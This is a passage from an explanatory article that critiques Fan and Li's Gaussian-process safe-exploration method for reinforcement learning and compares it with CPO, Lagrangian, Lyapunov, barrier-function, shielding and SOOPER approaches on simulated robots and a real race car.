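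The safety costs are odd, too. The better trajectory had more than twice the safety cost of the weaker one, although Fan and Li regard both as safe enough to start from. A fast runner's body probably rotates more than a slow one's without being closer to a fall. If so, the safety signal partly measures speed, and an agent that minimised it would run slowly.

### The missing comparisons

The only other learning algorithm in the experiments is ordinary DDPG, which has no safety mechanism. Fan and Li discuss constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an established method for keeping expected safety costs under a limit, but they did not run it. A simpler test would have been to add the Guard Network's estimate of G to the reward objective and leave out the GP. If that agent had fallen as rarely as the one with the GP, the GP would be unnecessary. Fan and Li could also have kept the GP's uncertainty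 and discarded its predictions, so that the agent avoided unfamiliar actions without estimating their danger. This would have shown whether the safety signal does more than keep the agent near its initial data.

DDPG's exploration noise may also have affected the comparison, since Fan and Li's printed algorithm adds none. If they ran it as printed, their agent may have fallen less partly because its actions had no added noise.

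Both tasks are simulations, and the half cheetah moves in a single plane, so it cannot fall sideways. Fan and Li don't report δ, σ or the type of kernel, which makes the results difficult to reproduce.

Fan and Li name two open problems, the computing time that safety estimates add to training and the effect of the initial trajectory on the method. They hope that a statistical description of that effect could one day provide "statistical guarantees on the safety of the training process".

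## How does it compare with other ways of making exploration safe?

Methods for safe exploration differ in what they model, how they impose safety, and what they need before training starts. Fan and Li's method models the change in safety from one step to the next and imposes safety through a penalty on the policy. For harder tasks, it also needs one safe recording. Several alternatives protect better during training but need more in advance, usually a controller that engineers already trust.

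### Limits on expected cost

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017 for constrained Markov decision processes, which set a limit on expected cost. At every update, CPO looks for the policy change that raises the reward most without exceeding that limit. *Almost surely safe exploration and exploitation for deep reinforcement learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that CPO replaces this problem with an easier approximation. The approximation is accurate only for policies close to the current one, so CPO also keeps each update small.

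Lagrangian methods put the limit into the objective. The learner maximises

reward − λ · (cost − limit)

and raises λ while the cost is above the limit. With a limit of 10, a cost of 14 and λ = 2, the deduction is 8. The multiplier λ does a similar job to the penalty weight M in Fan and Li's objective, but the algorithm adjusts λ during training, whereas the user has to choose M. However, λ grows only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so an agent that starts with a low λ may have many accidents first.

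Fan and Li acknowledge that CPO handles large problems well and produces safe policies during training. But they object that it is hard to extend beyond its own family of learning algorithms, which, unlike DDPG, need fresh data from the current policy.

Chow and colleagues also work with a cost limit, but they turn it into a test that applies at each state. They start from a policy that already meets the limit and use its expected costs to build a Lyapunov function L, which acts as an allowance for the cost still to come. A new policy must satisfy

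L(s) ≥ average of [ cost + L(s′) ]

in every state. The cost of each step then comes out of the allowance, so the expected total from the start can't exceed L at the start. If that value is within the limit, so is the policy.

Unlike Fan and Li's test, this one can reject action B in the earlier example, where A and B led to the same state but A cost 0.5 and B cost 1.5. Suppose the allowance is 1.2 now and 0.5 in the next state. A needs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and passes, while B needs 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 and fails. Chow and colleagues can reject B because L comes from an earlier policy and stays fixed during the test, whereas Fan and Li measure each policy against its own safety value.

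### Models of the machine

The closest earlier method to Fan and Li's is that of Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), which also combines a Lyapunov function with a GP. Fan and Li repeat the earlier paper's explanation with the sign reversed, describing a system that goes "uphill" rather than "downhill". Berkenkamp and colleagues had also used a value function as the Lyapunov function in their experiments.

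Berkenkamp and colleagues, however, use the GP differently, to learn the errors in an engineer's approximate model of the machine. The corrected model predicts the next state, and the GP's uncertainty gives an upper limit on the Lyapunov function there. An action passes the safety test if this limit is far enough below the function's current value. Their theory assumes the Lyapunov function is given, so a reckless action that leads further from the target can fail the test.

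Learning begins with a policy known to stabilise the machine in a small region. As new data improve the model, the algorithm adjusts the policy to enlarge the region from which the machine is sure to recover. In one illustration, the region reached its full size after 30 measurements. In the main experiment, a simulated pendulum never fell during learning.

The grid of states limits the method to small machines. The method also relies on someone resetting the machine by hand at every time step, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. The resets are needed because the algorithm picks the most informative safe state to measure next, which may be far from the current one.

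*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) corrects individual actions instead. A barrier function is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. A typical rule limits how quickly it may fall. For example, if a robot is 1 metre from a wall and may lose at most a fifth of that distance per step, it must still be at least 0.8 metres away after the next step. If the GP's prediction could be wrong by 0.05 metres, the robot has to aim for at least 0.85 metres. The algorithm makes the smallest correction to the learner's action that satisfies the rule.

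Zhao, He and Liu (2023) use a similar safeguard in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*. They train the GP on a dataset collected beforehand and show how to choose the data so that the safety guarantee holds. Their simulations had almost no safety violations.

Fan and Li do not model the machine's dynamics. Their GP predicts a single number, whereas a dynamics model of the half cheetah would have to predict 17 state variables, including how they change when a foot strikes the ground. They also do not need an engineer to supply an approximate model.

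By doing without a model of the dynamics, Fan and Li gave up the ability to look ahead. An algorithm with such a model can predict an action's effects several steps ahead before the robot takes it, and can train the policy in simulation, where failures do no harm. Fan and Li's agent has to experience the consequences first. It could still check the bound l before each action, but the method includes no backup controller to take over if the action failed the check.

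### Safety critics

An agent can reject dangerous actions without a model of the machine by using a safety critic, a network that estimates how much danger follows an action. The Guard Network is a safety critic in this sense, although Fan and Li never use its output to judge an action directly.

Fan and Li discuss a related method by Eysenbach and colleagues, which trains a second policy to return the agent to its starting state. Each policy has its own value function, and the agent abandons an attempt early when necessary. Fan and Li object that the second policy is not guaranteed to perform well and that switching between policies can make the agent very cautious. These criticisms are fair, but the second policy gives the agent a way to respond to danger, even if it may fail, and Fan and Li's method has no such response.

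Later work, such as *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2021), developed critics further. Wendl and colleagues list it among methods that can handle large problems but vary in their guarantees and in how well they keep training safe.

### A Gaussian process for the safety of states

Lin and colleagues do not cite Fan and Li, but they also use a GP without modelling the dynamics. Their GP predicts the safety value of a state, and the agent receives a measurement of this value at every state it visits. A state counts as safe if the GP's lower bound on its safety value is at or above a set threshold. The GP learns a fixed function from direct measurements, so it avoids the changing policies and network errors that weaken Fan and Li's guarantee.

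The algorithm can't predict where a particular action will lead, so it assumes a maximum distance that the state can move in one step and checks sample points within that distance. If all of them are safe, the agent may take any action. Otherwise, the agent returns to the start. With a maximum step of 1 metre, an agent 2 metres from danger could carry on, but an agent half a metre away would have to return.

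This requires an initial set of safe states and a known way to return to the start, which is easy in a simulator but not for a robot in mid-stride. The check also suits simple movements better than walking. In the two basic navigation tasks, the state is just the agent's position on a plane. For a walking robot, the states within one step's reach might almost always include some in which it is falling, so it would hardly explore.

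Fan and Li tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks against CPO, two methods related to CPO, and an algorithm with no safety mechanism. In the first navigation task, the new algorithm's average total cost stayed close to zero throughout training, though its agent still entered unsafe states a few times. CPO and the two related methods ended with a cost of about 2, although their limit was zero. In a further test, the start and the target were in separate safe areas with no safe route between them, and the agent correctly never reached the target. Fan and Li acknowledge that frequent resets also slow exploration when a safe route exists.

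### A backup controller

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes a safer one when necessary. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) combine a shield with GPs, one for each state variable, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. They do not cite Fan and Li either. They assume that engineers have already built a simple backup controller and know a set of states in which it can keep the machine indefinitely.

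Before each action, the algorithm predicts what would happen if the agent took that action once and the backup controller then took over. The GPs give a range of possible states for every later step. If all these ranges stay within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup controller's set, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately. The agent can therefore leave the controller's set as long as the backup controller is predicted to bring it back.

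On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall and Belardinelli allow a failure probability of 0.0001 per step. This adds up to at most 0.1 over a 1,000-step run, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run is at least 0.90. The guarantee depends on the GPs being well calibrated and the predictions being roughly normally distributed.

They compared the shield with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a λ penalty to a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The shielded agent had a safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training on all ten tasks. Three of them show how the benefits varied:

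| Task | Measure | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Safety probability | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.00 |
| | Return | 1,000 | 1,005 | 624 |
| Mountain car | Safety probability | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.884 |
| | Return | 91.3 | −30.4 | 73.2 |
| Cart-pole at a target speed | Safety probability | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.811 |
| | Return | 30.7 | 152.0 | 171.0 |

On the mountain car task, where a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill, the shielded agent was the safest and most successful of the three. On the cart-pole task, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, staying safe made it lose most of the reward. Goodall and Belardinelli say the comparison is uneven because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller.

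The perfect score on Hopper came entirely from the backup controller, because the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright but did not learn to hop forward under the shield. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the difficulty of finding a good backup controller and a large enough safe set for a robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground. The half cheetah would pose the same difficulty and has more state variables.

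The safety probabilities also describe only the end of training, whereas Fan and Li wanted to prevent accidents throughout. The shielded agent had safety violations early on, before the GPs were well calibrated. The algorithm in the appendix of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* begins training with random experience, which could be dangerous on a real robot.

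In the appendix's cart-pole tests with 1,000 data points, choosing an action took about 0.75 seconds when the shield looked 5 steps ahead and 6.5 seconds when it looked 100 steps ahead. The main alternative, which samples many possible futures, took up to 116 seconds. Even 0.75 seconds is too long for a robot that has to react many times a second. Fan and Li's method has an advantage here because the robot only runs the actor network during an episode and the method uses the GP between episodes.

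### A safe policy to fall back on

Wendl and colleagues replace the backup controller with any cautious policy that meets a cost limit. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator or from previously recorded data. For each action the agent proposes, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

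For example, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already used 4. Ignoring discounting, an action with an estimated future cost of 3 brings the total to 7, so the agent may take it. If the estimate is 7 instead, the total is 11 and the agent has to switch.

The estimate comes from a safety critic, with a penalty added for uncertainty at each step. Fan and Li had the main components of a similar method, but they applied the pessimism to the change in safety instead of the total. SOOPER also makes unfamiliar actions more attractive in simulated training, where mistakes do no harm, but treats them as riskier on the real machine. Fan and Li's method has to balance caution and exploration in a single objective that trains the policy for its next real episode.

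SOOPER trains its policy inside a learned model of the machine. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, a cautious policy that is safe, and known limits on how sharply the dynamics can vary, including the norm that Fan and Li had to estimate. The safety guarantee covers only the expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave stricter requirements on particular states to future work.

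In its experiments, SOOPER used a group of neural networks instead of a GP and took their disagreement as the uncertainty. This allows the method to handle larger problems, but the guarantee then depends on the disagreement reliably indicating the error. In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy was trained with altered physics, and training then continued with the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on every task and performed at least as well as any competing method that also did so. It also worked on a pendulum task in which the agent saw only camera images.

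SOOPER's most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind three tyres while choosing actions 60 times a second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the initial policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout training. Fan and Li have no comparable evidence from a physical machine.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it models | How it imposes safety | What it needs beforehand |
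|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Li | Safety change | Penalty on the policy | Safety signal; a safe recording for harder tasks |
| CPO | Expected reward and cost | Constrained update | Cost limit |
| Lagrangian methods | Expected reward and cost | Adjustable penalty | Cost limit |
| Chow and colleagues | Expected cost | Constrained update | Cost limit; a policy that meets it |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Dynamics | Exploration only within a certified region | Approximate model; Lyapunov function; initial safe policy |
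| Cheng and colleagues | Dynamics | Corrected action | Barrier function |
| Lin and colleagues | Safety of each state | Return to the start | Safety threshold; initial safe states; a way back |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Dynamics | Override by a backup controller | Backup controller and its safe set |
| Wendl and colleagues | Dynamics and future cost | Switch to a cautious policy | Cost limit; a safe policy |

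Fan and Li's recording is easier to provide, because a person could make one by remote control without writing a controller. But a recording covers only the states the robot passed through, so it can't take over when the learner reaches a new one. If the recording came from a working controller, engineers might do better to keep that controller available during training, as Wendl and colleagues do.

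### The authors' later research

Fan and Li soon turned to checking neural controllers mathematically. In October 2019, they and three co-authors published *ReachNN*, which the group's *Publications* page describes as a formal verification method. It approximates a neural controller with polynomials to calculate which states the controlled machine can reach. If none of those states is dangerous, the controller is safe under the assumptions of the analysis. Fan and Li followed it with *POLAR* in 2022 and a faster version in 2023.

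Li's group later returned to safe reinforcement learning without Fan. At ICLR in 2025, Guo, Li and colleagues presented a method that learns from recorded data alone, so the learner causes no accidents while training. The user can change the cost limit, even to below the cost of the safest recorded run. At NeurIPS the same year, Ahmad, Li and colleagues used barrier functions to train large numbers of agents to coordinate with one another and to control their own movements safely.
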